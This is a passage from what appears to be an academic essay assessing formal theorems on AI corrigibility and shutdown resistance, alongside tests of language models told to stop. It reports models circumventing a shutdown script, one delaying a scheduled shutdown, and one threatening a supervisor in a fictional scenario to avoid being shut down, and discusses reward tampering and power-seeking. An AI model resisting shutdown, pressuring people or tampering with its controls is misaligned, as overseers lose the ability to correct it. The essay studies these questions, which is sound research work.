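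The workshop version also penalises the agent for changing its own scores and weights, or for getting a human to change them. This discourages tampering, but it could also discourage the agent from reporting a fault in its scores, since its programmers would then correct the fault. The paper claims to be the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Its five criteria don't require an agent to repair its safety measures or report their failure, so the complaint about redefinition applies to the word "complete".

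### Why a fixed bonus for obedience can run out

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli and colleagues argue that a strict ranking, with obedience first, follows from what people want a shutdown command to do. They ask for an agent that never blocks shutdown when told to stop, never causes shutdown when told to carry on, and judges tasks independently of the shutdown instruction. Their argument offers a reply to critics who might say that ranking obedience first is just a convenient way to get the desired theorem.

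They show that the agent's utility must then be a sum of two parts, one for the task and one for shutting down or staying on, and that the second must depend on what the human has asked for. The second part is in effect a bonus for obeying her, and it has to exceed anything the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If disobeying gains at most 10 on a task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task. With three tasks, disobeying could gain 30, which is more than the bonus, so the agent would disobey. A bonus of 31 would be enough for three tasks but not for four.

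No finite bonus for obedience works for every possible number of tasks. An infinite one doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer tell a better way of doing its job from a worse one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their title means that no number of task gains can outweigh one act of disobedience.

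This is a real finding because it shows that a natural plan, giving the agent a large enough bonus for obeying, can't work in general. But it assumes that the possible gains have no upper limit. If each task counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before and no task can gain more than 10, all future tasks together can't gain more than 100, so a bonus of 101 would always be enough. Nayebi can use finite weights in a single round because the task reward has a limit. Strict ranking is necessary only if obedience must outweigh unlimited gains.

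Strict ranking also has a serious drawback when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan has a 99.99% chance of a proper shutdown but gets no work done, while another has a 99.98% chance and does work worth 10. An agent that ranks shutdown strictly above work chooses the first plan, however valuable the work. If a proper shutdown instead earned a finite bonus of 1,000, the agent would choose the second plan, because it would expect to lose 0.1 and gain 10. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with the rule "do not kill", which might forbid a robot from ever driving a car. They think the shutdown command is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. That helps with what happens after a shutdown, but it doesn't prevent the agent from giving up all its work to make a shutdown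 slightly more reliable.

### When the deference score is wrong

So far, the agent's scores have been exactly what the designers intended. Suppose instead that training produces a deference score that is slightly too weak, giving 0.8 for waiting and −0.8 for acting without approval. In the two-score example, a weight of 11 is no longer enough:

WAIT: 11 × 0.8 − 10 = −1.2

ACT: 11 × (−0.8) + 10 = 1.2

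The weight now has to exceed 10/0.8 = 12.5. Designers can allow for such errors by making the weight larger than necessary.

If the learned score ranks actions in the wrong order, a larger weight meant to make the agent safe can instead make it follow the faulty score. Suppose that in some unusual situation the score is −1 for waiting for approval and +1 for acting without it, while the task reward is 10 for waiting and −10 for acting. With a weight of 9, the totals are 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so the agent waits. With a weight of 11, the totals are −1 and 1, so it acts without approval.

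Nayebi gives a bound on how often errors lead to failure in a single round. In the two-score version it is:

Pr(failure) ≤ (planning error + 4 × model error) / (2*w* − 2B)

Here *w* is the deference weight, and model error is the largest gap between the learned total and the true total. With *w* = 11 and B = 10, the denominator is 2, so a combined error of 0.02 would limit the chance of failure to 1%. The full theorem adds three such terms, one each for acting without approval, lying and having too much impact.

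Raising the weight *w* increases the bound's denominator, but it also magnifies any error in the deference score. If that score can be wrong by as much as *e*, the model error can be as large as *w* × *e*. The model-error part of the bound then stays above 2*e*, however large *w* is.

The theorem also requires more than the paper's abstract suggests. It requires a limit on the *largest* error in any possible situation, whereas the abstract refers to scores learned to a certain mean-squared error, which is an average. If the deference score is backwards in one situation out of a million and perfect in the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but its largest error is 2. A capable agent might find a way to bring about that rare situation, in which the score rewards it for acting alone.

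A bigger problem is that the theorem measures planning error by the *true* scores, not the learned ones. An agent that disobeys with probability *P* falls short of the best possible true total by at least *P* times the margin in the bottom line. So anyone who assumes that the planning error is small has already assumed that the agent rarely disobeys. An agent that planned perfectly by a badly learned score would have a large planning error by this measure, and its developers would learn very little from the bound. The error bound therefore adds less to the single-round theorem than it appears to.

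### Obedience over many rounds

An agent that gets the most points for deferring in each round need not defer over its whole life, as a simple example shows. The example leaves out the task and assumes that the agent gets no points after it has shut down. The agent expects an order to stop in this round and no such orders later, and each round counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before.

WAIT: 1, and then nothing

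ACT: −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = −1 + 9 = 8

The agent disobeys now so that it can keep earning points for obedience in later rounds. Rewarding obedience in each round therefore doesn't guarantee obedience over time, so a theorem about many rounds isn't trivial.

Nayebi's multi-step theorem requires the benefit of behaving well now to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. This can happen only if the agent cares very little about the future. Nayebi says the conditions can hold, in the best case, when a reward in the next round is worth less than a third of the same reward now (γ < 1/3), and that designers can limit the size of rewards if γ is higher.

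Both claims look too optimistic. The margin that protects low impact can't exceed the low-impact weight. But the later rounds include four safety scores whose weights are at least that large, and each round's total can range from fully negative to fully positive. The later rounds can therefore be worth more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times the low-impact weight, so the margin can be sure to outweigh them only if γ is below 1/9. Limiting rewards doesn't obviously help either. If every round's total must lie between −K and K, behaving well now can gain at most 2K, while the later rounds can be worth 2Kγ/(1 − γ), which is at least as much once γ reaches 1/2.

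The bounds also weaken quickly as rounds are added:

- The bound on failure multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. Even at γ = 1/3, ten rounds multiply them by 29,524.
- The model includes a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far humans have lost control. Over 100 rounds, the theorem limits the chance that the meter passes 0.9 to about 99.6%, even if the agent never fails.
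- The guarantee that people benefit holds only if the expected task reward in every round is at least B. Since B is the maximum, every round would have to go as well as possible, and the amount of error that the formula allows would then be zero.

Unlike the single-round version, the theorem also covers successors, but it defines the action that creates a new agent so that the new agent inherits the same scores. The agent cannot build a successor with different scores, so the objection that the model leaves out a way to resist is correct in the case of successors. The rest of the multi-step result is mostly a warning that points for obedience can give the agent a reason to stay switched on.

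### Checking an agent that somebody has changed

Nayebi also asks what people could do if an attacker rewrote the agent's scores, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. For any program, we can construct an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops. A program that could always predict whether an agent will violate corrigibility could therefore also determine which programs stop, which is impossible.

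This result is true and assumes nothing about obedience, but it has little to do with corrigibility. The same argument would show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever print the word "banana". The result rules out a universal checker, but it may still be possible to check agents of a particular kind. Developers who can choose which agents to build don't need a method that works on all of them.

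Nayebi recommends repeated audits in place of a general safety filter, and proves that a checker can audit an agent efficiently over a limited number of steps. The test samples the agent's behaviour and passes the agent if the estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter. The theorem defines an agent as safe only if that chance is zero, but an agent that disobeyed in one run out of ten would usually pass. Developers could set a stricter threshold, but a finite number of samples can't show that the chance is exactly zero.

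### Learning to recognise an order

Nayebi thinks the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, which means collecting enough data and training each score accurately. For a language model, Nayebi suggests basing the deference score on the probability that the model produces the marker that ends its output. That probability is easy to measure, but a model can end its output while a program it started keeps running. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown is simple only for simple systems. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network, for example, could be dangerous.

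An agent also has to recognise who is entitled to give the order. When Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons language models gave for not stopping, suspicion of the request accounted for 7.8% of them on one set of coding tasks and 38.6% on a set of command-line tasks. Models mostly questioned whether orders about a production incident were authentic, but put the task first when the shutdown was scheduled. In one case, the model Kimi accepted that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but still delayed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". A deference score trained on one kind of order could easily be wrong about another, and if it treated "just let me submit this first" as deference, the large weight would reinforce the mistake.

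Benavoli and colleagues are doubtful about learning obedience from people's preferences. If the training data doesn't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever answer is more common, so it tries to cause its own shutdown if most examples favour stopping and to prevent it if most favour carrying on. If the data records what the human wanted but has too few examples, the agent may obey in some situations and not in others. They recommend building the priority for shutdown into the agent and learning only the task from data. Nayebi likewise says that in practice developers would hard-wire the five scores. Hard-wiring protects the ranking from bad data, but the agent would still need to learn to tell whether an order had been given and whether it had really stopped.

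Even an accurate score may not become the agent's goal. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post, proposes changing an agent's rewards to make it corrigible. A commenter objected that a model might ignore the reward it was given. The author agreed that current models don't optimise for reward, but expected future ones to become more goal-directed, and replied that the changed rewards would at least reinforce corrigible behaviour consistently. That is a reasonable case for trying such rewards in training, but it doesn't support applying Nayebi's theorems to the trained model, because the gaps between the weights constrain only an agent that maximises the weighted total.

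## Theorems that predict resistance, and tests of real models

A theorem that predicts resistance has to give the agent a way to resist and enough reason to use it. If theorems that predict no resistance are empty because they exclude these conditions, theorems that predict resistance seem just as empty for including them. This objection only partly applies to the best-known results that predict resistance. They count how many goals would make staying switched on the better choice, without assuming that any particular agent wants to stay on.

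### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent that plans perfectly would usually do if we didn't know its goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal gives 10 to one of these three outcomes, 5 to another and 0 to the last. There are six ways to hand out the numbers:

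| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six goals favour staying alive because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. Turner and colleagues generalise this count by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would leave, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so the count tends to favour avoiding shutdown.

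A state's power is defined as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do starting from that state. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A permanent shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A room with two states, where the agent can settle in whichever is better, has a power of 2/3.

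This theorem predicts a preference for survival without assuming that Pac-Man has one. It also shows that what matters in the environment is how many options survival and death each leave open. But a third of the goals in the table favour death, and the theorem can't be used to tell which kind of goal a particular agent will have.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the pattern holds for any *retargetable* decision-maker, even one that plans imperfectly. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if every setting that makes it choose from the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged into one that makes it choose from the larger set. If there are always *n* distinct rearrangements that do this, the settings that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least *n* to one.

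In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a player who picks an outcome at random survives two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power although it has no goal. The complaint about redefinition has some force here, because people who worry about power-seeking machines are not worried about random choices. In another example, a "stubborn" player heads for the ghost under every setting, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. They speculate that more useful learning algorithms will be more retargetable, since a general agent has to be able to take on many tasks. That is a reasonable worry, but developers could want an agent that can be given new tasks and still stops when told to, whatever its task, and the theorem doesn't rule out such an agent.

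### From most goals to most agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against predicting behaviour by counting goals. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

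In the table, replacing Pac-Man's death with four dream states gives six outcomes, each equally likely to get the highest number. Two thirds of the goals now favour Dreamland, whereas two thirds previously favoured avoiding the ghost. Thorstad offers defenders a choice. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike because they are much the same, but then they have given up the method of counting.

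The second answer is surely right, and it damages the argument less than Thorstad suggests. A defender can say that goals tend to depend on differences between fruits and not between dreams, so we should count only the distinctions that real goals depend on. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what training teaches agents to care about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Thorstad also calls the rearrangements "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, whether or not other arrangements of the same numbers would have made it resist. The most natural reply is that training could easily have produced one of those arrangements. Thorstad gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't just luck that these numbers aren't reversed, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him much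 more likely to harm her.

He is right that the number of bad options is a poor guide to the chance of choosing one. But the comparison assumes that the agent has had something like a decent upbringing. The two sides disagree about whether training provides one, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, include training in their formal model. They assume that an agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, though not necessarily the one its developers used. Many reward functions usually meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted the training data, and when the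 developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else and go on to states that never came up in training. The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the agent has learned a goal that gives a reward of 10 for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 3 for each visit to a workshop. It can visit the workshop repeatedly, and after discounting, all those visits together are worth as much as two immediate ones.

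| | Shut down | Keep visiting the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Goal with the two rewards swapped | 3 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

The agent shuts down under the original goal but not under the swapped one. Neither state came up in training, so the two goals fit the training data equally well. If there are *n* places like the workshop, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, so the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). That is at least 75% with three such places and at least 99% with 99.

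Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits the training data. They list this decisive premise among several simplifying assumptions that they would like other researchers to relax or investigate. Another is that no reward is negative, which rules out goals that would make an agent expect only losses from carrying on and so do better to stop.

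Thorstad objects that, under the equal-likelihood premise, an agent's training gives no indication of how it will act in any situation that did not come up in training. He imagines a person who finds somebody's pet albino snake unattended. The person has never seen an albino snake, but has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, and so leaves it alone. On Krakovna and Kramar's premise, an agent with the same experience would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake. Thorstad argues that current systems don't behave like this, because they learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

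CoinRun itself supports him. Countless strange goals would have fitted the training levels, including goals about places the agent had never seen. But the agent learned a simple rule close to the intended one, and followed it consistently in the new levels. The example shows that training can teach the wrong goal, but it is poor evidence that all wrong goals are equally likely.

The theorem's conclusion could still hold if the goals were somewhat unequal in likelihood. If each goal that favours shutdown were *r* times as likely as each of its counterparts, the chance that the agent accepted shutdown could be as high as *r*/(*r* + *n*). Before acceptance could become the more likely result, training would have to favour it by more than three to one with three workshops, or more than 99 to one with 99. Training might meet even the higher threshold, because an agent that had learned a general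 rule about obeying stop orders would apply it to all 99 cases at once. Thorstad accepts the weaker worry that developers may give their systems too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. The result seems most useful in support of this worry, since it shows what could go wrong if training did leave an agent's attitude to shutdown open, and gives developers a reason not to leave it open.

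### An agent that doesn't mind tampering

Thornley takes a different approach in *The shutdown problem*. He does not count goals, but starts from an agent that already has preferences and asks when it will interfere with its button. In his model the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

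| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y |
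| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care about moving probability between things it is indifferent between |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tampered, if everything else is the same |

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause a press. This follows because, in the model, the agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, so tampering uses no resources. The agent doesn't mind tampering either, so staying on after tampering is just as good to it as staying on without tampering. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make a press, and by Better Chances the agent picks the one most likely to give it what it prefers.

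Among the theorems that predict resistance, this one is the most open to the objection that it is empty. It shows that an agent will tamper if it wants to stay on, loses nothing by tampering and has no objection to tampering. If we give the reassuring theorems no credit because they assume agents that rank blocking last, we should give this one little credit, because it assumes an agent that doesn't mind blocking at all.

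Thornley's other two theorems are more substantive. One shows that a useful agent with complete preferences, meaning preferences without preferential gaps, will seldom lack preferences about shutdown. For example, such an agent might have the goal of discovering facts. It can live a short life or a long one, and discover from zero to five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer either the short life or the long one.

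The remaining theorem drops the assumption that the agent loses nothing by tampering. An agent that is patient enough to be useful should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it also sees no value in an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up the 50 facts when it must do so to prevent shutdown and discover the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, which few people would guess from the conditions alone.

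Thornley intends these theorems mainly to guide design. Developers who want an agent that won't manipulate its shutdown button have to make it violate at least one of the conditions, and they can use the lists to consider which one. He points out that Armstrong's indifferent agents violate Option Set Independence and that his own POST agents violate completeness.

#### When somebody asks the agent to stop

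Thorstad's main objection to the first theorem is that nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

Thorstad adds a request to the model and argues that it changes two things. First, the request gives the agent information about the risk of carrying on. Suppose carrying on is usually worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, but the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on leads to a catastrophe worth −500. An urgent request might raise that chance to 5%.

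BEFORE THE REQUEST: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

AFTER THE REQUEST: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5

The agent now prefers shutdown, so by the other half of Thornley's theorem it will press the button itself. It also no longer satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind tampering with the button after somebody has asked it to stop, even if it would not otherwise mind.

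Neither change makes the theorem false. The proof still holds if an agent wants to stay on after hearing the request and doesn't mind tampering. But the request makes those premises less plausible for an agent that gives some weight to people's wishes and warnings. Defenders can answer that an agent with badly wrong goals may give them no weight, as Carey's robot with the sign error did. Thorstad replies that defenders then have to argue for that claim, which is much stronger than the claim that an agent won't do *everything* we want. He points out that such an agent could still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

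Thornley defends his premise against the obvious way to violate it, which is to train agents to dislike tampering. He gives two reasons why nobody could rely on such training. First, the agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers thought to penalise, and there seems to be no simple formula that covers the rest. Second, the dislike might hold throughout training but give way when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Both problems are more serious given his theorem about patience, because a patient agent will put resources into finding a kind of interference that its trainers missed.

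This is a good argument against depending on a trained aversion, but not a good argument for expecting agents to lack one. Anyone who wants assurance that an agent is safe has to rule out a narrow or weak aversion, and Thornley is right that nobody can do that yet. But a prediction that agents will resist needs evidence that the aversion is usually too narrow or too weak.

### Turner's clash with utility theory

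Some critics of corrigibility research suspect that no sensible agent could be corrigible. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, tried to make this suspicion precise in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem shows that an agent with orderly preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility.

Turner's agent lives for ten steps and receives a reward only for the state it is in at the end, which can be A, B or C. People will correct it at the start unless it disables the correction, and once corrected it has to go where they send it. Disabling the correction leaves it free to choose where it goes. Turner calls the agent *weakly* corrigible if letting the correction happen is among its best options, and *strictly* corrigible if disabling the correction never is.

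Suppose first that people only ever want to send the agent to A. If the reward depends only on the letter, at most a third of reward functions make the agent even weakly corrigible, by the same kind of counting as in the Pac-Man table. TurnTrout adds on his own site that if the reward can also depend on whether people corrected the agent, at most a quarter make it strictly corrigible.

But people also want to be able to send the agent to A, B or C, depending on what they decide. R(A), R(B) and R(C) are the rewards at A, B and C.

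- If the reward depends only on the letter, an agent that is weakly corrigible in all three cases needs R(A), R(B) and R(C) each to be at least as high as the others. They must all be equal, so the agent doesn't care where it ends up.
- Strict corrigibility is then impossible, because R(A) would have to be higher than R(A).
- If the agent gets 2 for ending up anywhere after a correction and 1 for ending up anywhere without one, it is strictly corrigible in all three cases. But put it in a world where people would leave it alone unless it manipulated them into correcting it, and it gains 1 by manipulating them.

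Turner concludes that corrigibility of this kind conflicts with having any fixed, non-trivial ranking of final states. The argument is short and valid, but it depends on the premise that the agent cares only about the final state. One commenter pointed out that the proof fails if utility can depend on the whole trajectory, including the agent's actions along the way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows this, since an "outcome" can be an entire history. A penalty for disabling a correction at any step would then make the agent accept corrections without giving it a reason to seek them. Turner had considered such a penalty and called it a "hacky prohibition", and the commenter replied that the proof may show that we need such prohibitions.

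The commenter has the stronger logical argument, because the result rules out one way of writing a corrigible goal, not corrigibility for expected-utility maximisers in general. Turner's complaint is still fair as a point about explanation, since a penalty for the forbidden action raises all the familiar doubts about simply stipulating that the agent is averse to something. He suggested a reward that changes with the environment and penalises the agent for ending up more or less able to achieve various goals than if it had done nothing. Where doing nothing leads to shutdown, avoiding shutdown incurs the penalty. He says this works only in a narrow range of cases.

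In 2023 Turner added a note calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought it was a mistake to treat reward functions as an agent's goals. In his view, reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the trained network need not be trying to get reward. *The Veto Variable* applies the same caution to the theorems about optimal policies, and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

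### Language models told to stop

Tests of models' behaviour also bear on the dispute. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

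In this version, the only thing anyone had asked the models to do was solve the problems. Thorstad therefore finds the result unsurprising, and compares the models to Thornley's agent, which nobody asks to stop. The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task brought the figure to 67%, and telling it that the shutdown instruction took priority over literally any other brought it to 2%. (The study's highest rate, 97%, must come from another version of the test.)

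For two of the three models, adding the request that Thornley's theorem leaves out removed nearly all the resistance. Grok 4 is a problem for Thorstad's argument because it usually ignored a clear instruction to allow shutdown. It obeyed reliably only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. That wording corresponds to the strict ranking that Benavoli and colleagues recommend, and Grok 4 still disobeyed it about one time in fifty.

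#### Was it a misunderstanding?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear what people wanted. A model told to finish some problems, and also to allow a shutdown that will prevent it from finishing them, isn't told which instruction takes priority. According to Thorstad's account of their reanalysis, resistance disappeared completely when they told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening so that the developers could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

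The second result is more interesting, because a model that was trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder on hearing this news. So the reanalysis is good evidence that these models, in this test, had no strong drive to preserve themselves. It is weaker evidence against the theorems, which don't assume such a drive. The agent in the paperclip example resists because it can get more work done if it keeps running, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is fairly similar. But the models' resistance went away easily, whereas an agent that cared only about the maths would have kept resisting however clearly anyone explained the procedure.

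Misunderstanding can't explain every case. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi delayed a scheduled shutdown that it accepted as genuine. Thorstad describes another experiment, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon, and threatened him to get the shutdown cancelled. Thornley has this kind of behavior in mind when he says that an aversion to tampering with buttons may be too narrow, since the model pressured a person without tampering with the off switch.

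Thorstad thinks the maths test gives little support to fears of catastrophe because nothing in it was harmful, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance under clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. These are sensible reasons not to generalise, but they apply equally to the reassuring results. A model that stops without resisting during a maths quiz may behave differently when more is at stake. The three models that resisted most are also more than a year old.

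### Which assumptions the tests can check

Tests like these are most relevant to Thornley's premise that the agent doesn't mind tampering, but the maths test can't settle it. A model that got around the script could also solve more problems, so we can't tell whether it was indifferent to tampering or disliked it but thought the problems mattered more. A cleaner test would offer the model two ways of reaching the same result, only one of which interfered with its shutdown. The maths test also can't separate the two effects of a request that Thorstad describes. When GPT-5 stopped resisting, it may have taken the instruction as evidence that stopping was a good idea, or simply followed it.

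Researchers can also look for violations of completeness and transitivity by giving a model many pairs of options, as Cullen and colleagues did with lives of different lengths. Before they trained it, Qwen usually gave something up to change its shutdown time, the kind of trade that Thornley's theorem about patience predicts. But a model could make such trades for other reasons, so they don't show that it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

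Krakovna and Kramar's premise is harder to test as stated. Their theorem applies only when none of the states the agent can reach appeared in training. Outsiders seldom know what was in a language model's training data, though it almost certainly included stories about machines and off switches. The tests are evidence against the idea that training leaves behaviour in unfamiliar situations undetermined, since a sentence or two of explanation had a large and consistent effect on what the models did. To test the equal-likelihood premise itself, researchers would have to train many agents on the same data and see how their behaviour varied in a new situation.

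The behaviour of thirteen commercial models doesn't test Turner and colleagues' theorem. The theorem is about the proportion of all possible reward functions that favour staying on, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorem would still be correct even if every model on the market accepted shutdown.

Tests can't confirm that a real model meets the conditions of most of the reassuring theorems, because these require an agent *never* to do something. If a model allows shutdown in all of 100 independent trials, its true rate of resistance could still be about 3%. Good results also can't prove that a model is neutral in Thornley's sense, however many there are, though a single clear case of it giving something up to delay its shutdown would show that it isn't. Tests also reveal little about an agent's prior beliefs in the off-switch game or the largest error in a learned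 deference score, because testers may not have thought to include the situations that would expose a mistake.

Thorstad accepts that an agent with bad goals could have reason to hide them, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the agent can recognise the test. Researchers also can't stage the cases that matter most to both sides, in which a model has a real chance to cause a catastrophe and is asked to stop.

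## How to tell a substantive result from an empty one

Tests can seldom confirm that a real system meets a theorem's conditions, so people who want to rely on a corrigibility result first have to judge the theorem itself. Five questions help:

1. *Route.* Does the model contain an action that counts as resisting?
2. *Contrast.* Does a comparison agent take that action under the same assumptions about the environment?
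3. *Wording.* Can the author state the decisive premise without referring to resistance?
4. *Independence.* Could someone instil or check that premise without already knowing that the agent does not resist?
5. *Tolerance.* If the premise holds only approximately, does the conclusion weaken gradually, with a known bound?

Economists and philosophers of mathematics have long argued about results that seem to follow too easily from their assumptions. Some of their arguments support using these questions, and others count against it.

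### Route and contrast

A theorem about a model in which the agent has no way to resist can still be true and useful, but it depends on an unstated condition. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses a similar case in economics, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Akerlof leaves out guarantees, brand names and other arrangements that reassure buyers. Sugden treats this as legitimate, provided that the resulting hypothesis includes the words "if there are no such arrangements". Similarly, a theorem that leaves out successors is a result about agents that can't build them, and it is a mistake to drop that condition when stating the conclusion.

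Akerlof's model also shows how a contrast can establish the cause of a result. Suppose that cars are worth anything from £0 to £2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and half as much again to buyers. Only the owners know what each car is worth. At a price of £1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to buyers, so nobody buys, and the same happens at every other price. Now suppose that the owners know no more than the buyers. Owners then value a car at the average of £1,000 and buyers value it at £1,500, so cars sell.

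Only the sellers' knowledge has changed, so that must be what stops the trade. But Sugden points out that Akerlof has shown this only with everything else fixed at the values in his model. Similarly, if a contrast between two agents depends on one set of payoffs, we need further argument before we can apply it to others.

### Wording

The question about wording is meant to catch authors who define the problem away. The classic study of this is Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The class is discussing Euler's observation that in many solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student presents a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the answer is 0.

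One pupil, Delta, tightens the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude each new exception. Another pupil, Alpha, asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the equation. That would end the argument, but we would learn nothing about solids from the theorem. Their teacher calls Delta's method *monster-barring*. Lakatos shows in his footnotes that real mathematicians did much the same. Ludwig Schläfli, for example, denied that a certain star-shaped solid was a genuine polyhedron *because* it didn't satisfy the equation.

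An author does something similar by assuming that the agent is averse to resisting and giving no other reason to expect this aversion. Agents that would resist don't refute the theorem, because the definition excludes them. Sugden has a related worry about economic models. When a model's assumptions don't fit together naturally, he argues, readers will suspect that the author chose them to produce a predetermined result.

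But a definition introduced to save a theorem can turn out to be a good one. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the polyhedra that satisfy Euler's equation turned out to be the ones that can be deformed into a sphere, a class worth studying for its own sake. Similarly, the definition of shutdown instructability explicitly requires obedience, yet Carey and Everitt connected obedience and vigilance to a condition on how well people do when their values change. So a premise that mentions resistance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the result is empty.

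### Independence

In the sequel to *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos's teacher suggests that a better way to handle exceptions is to find the step of the proof that fails. The proof of Euler's equation begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest flat, as though it were made of rubber. The picture frame can't be stretched flat this way, so the teacher restricts the theorem to solids that can. Unlike Alpha's sarcastic definition, this condition can be checked without counting corners, edges and faces, so the theorem is informative again.

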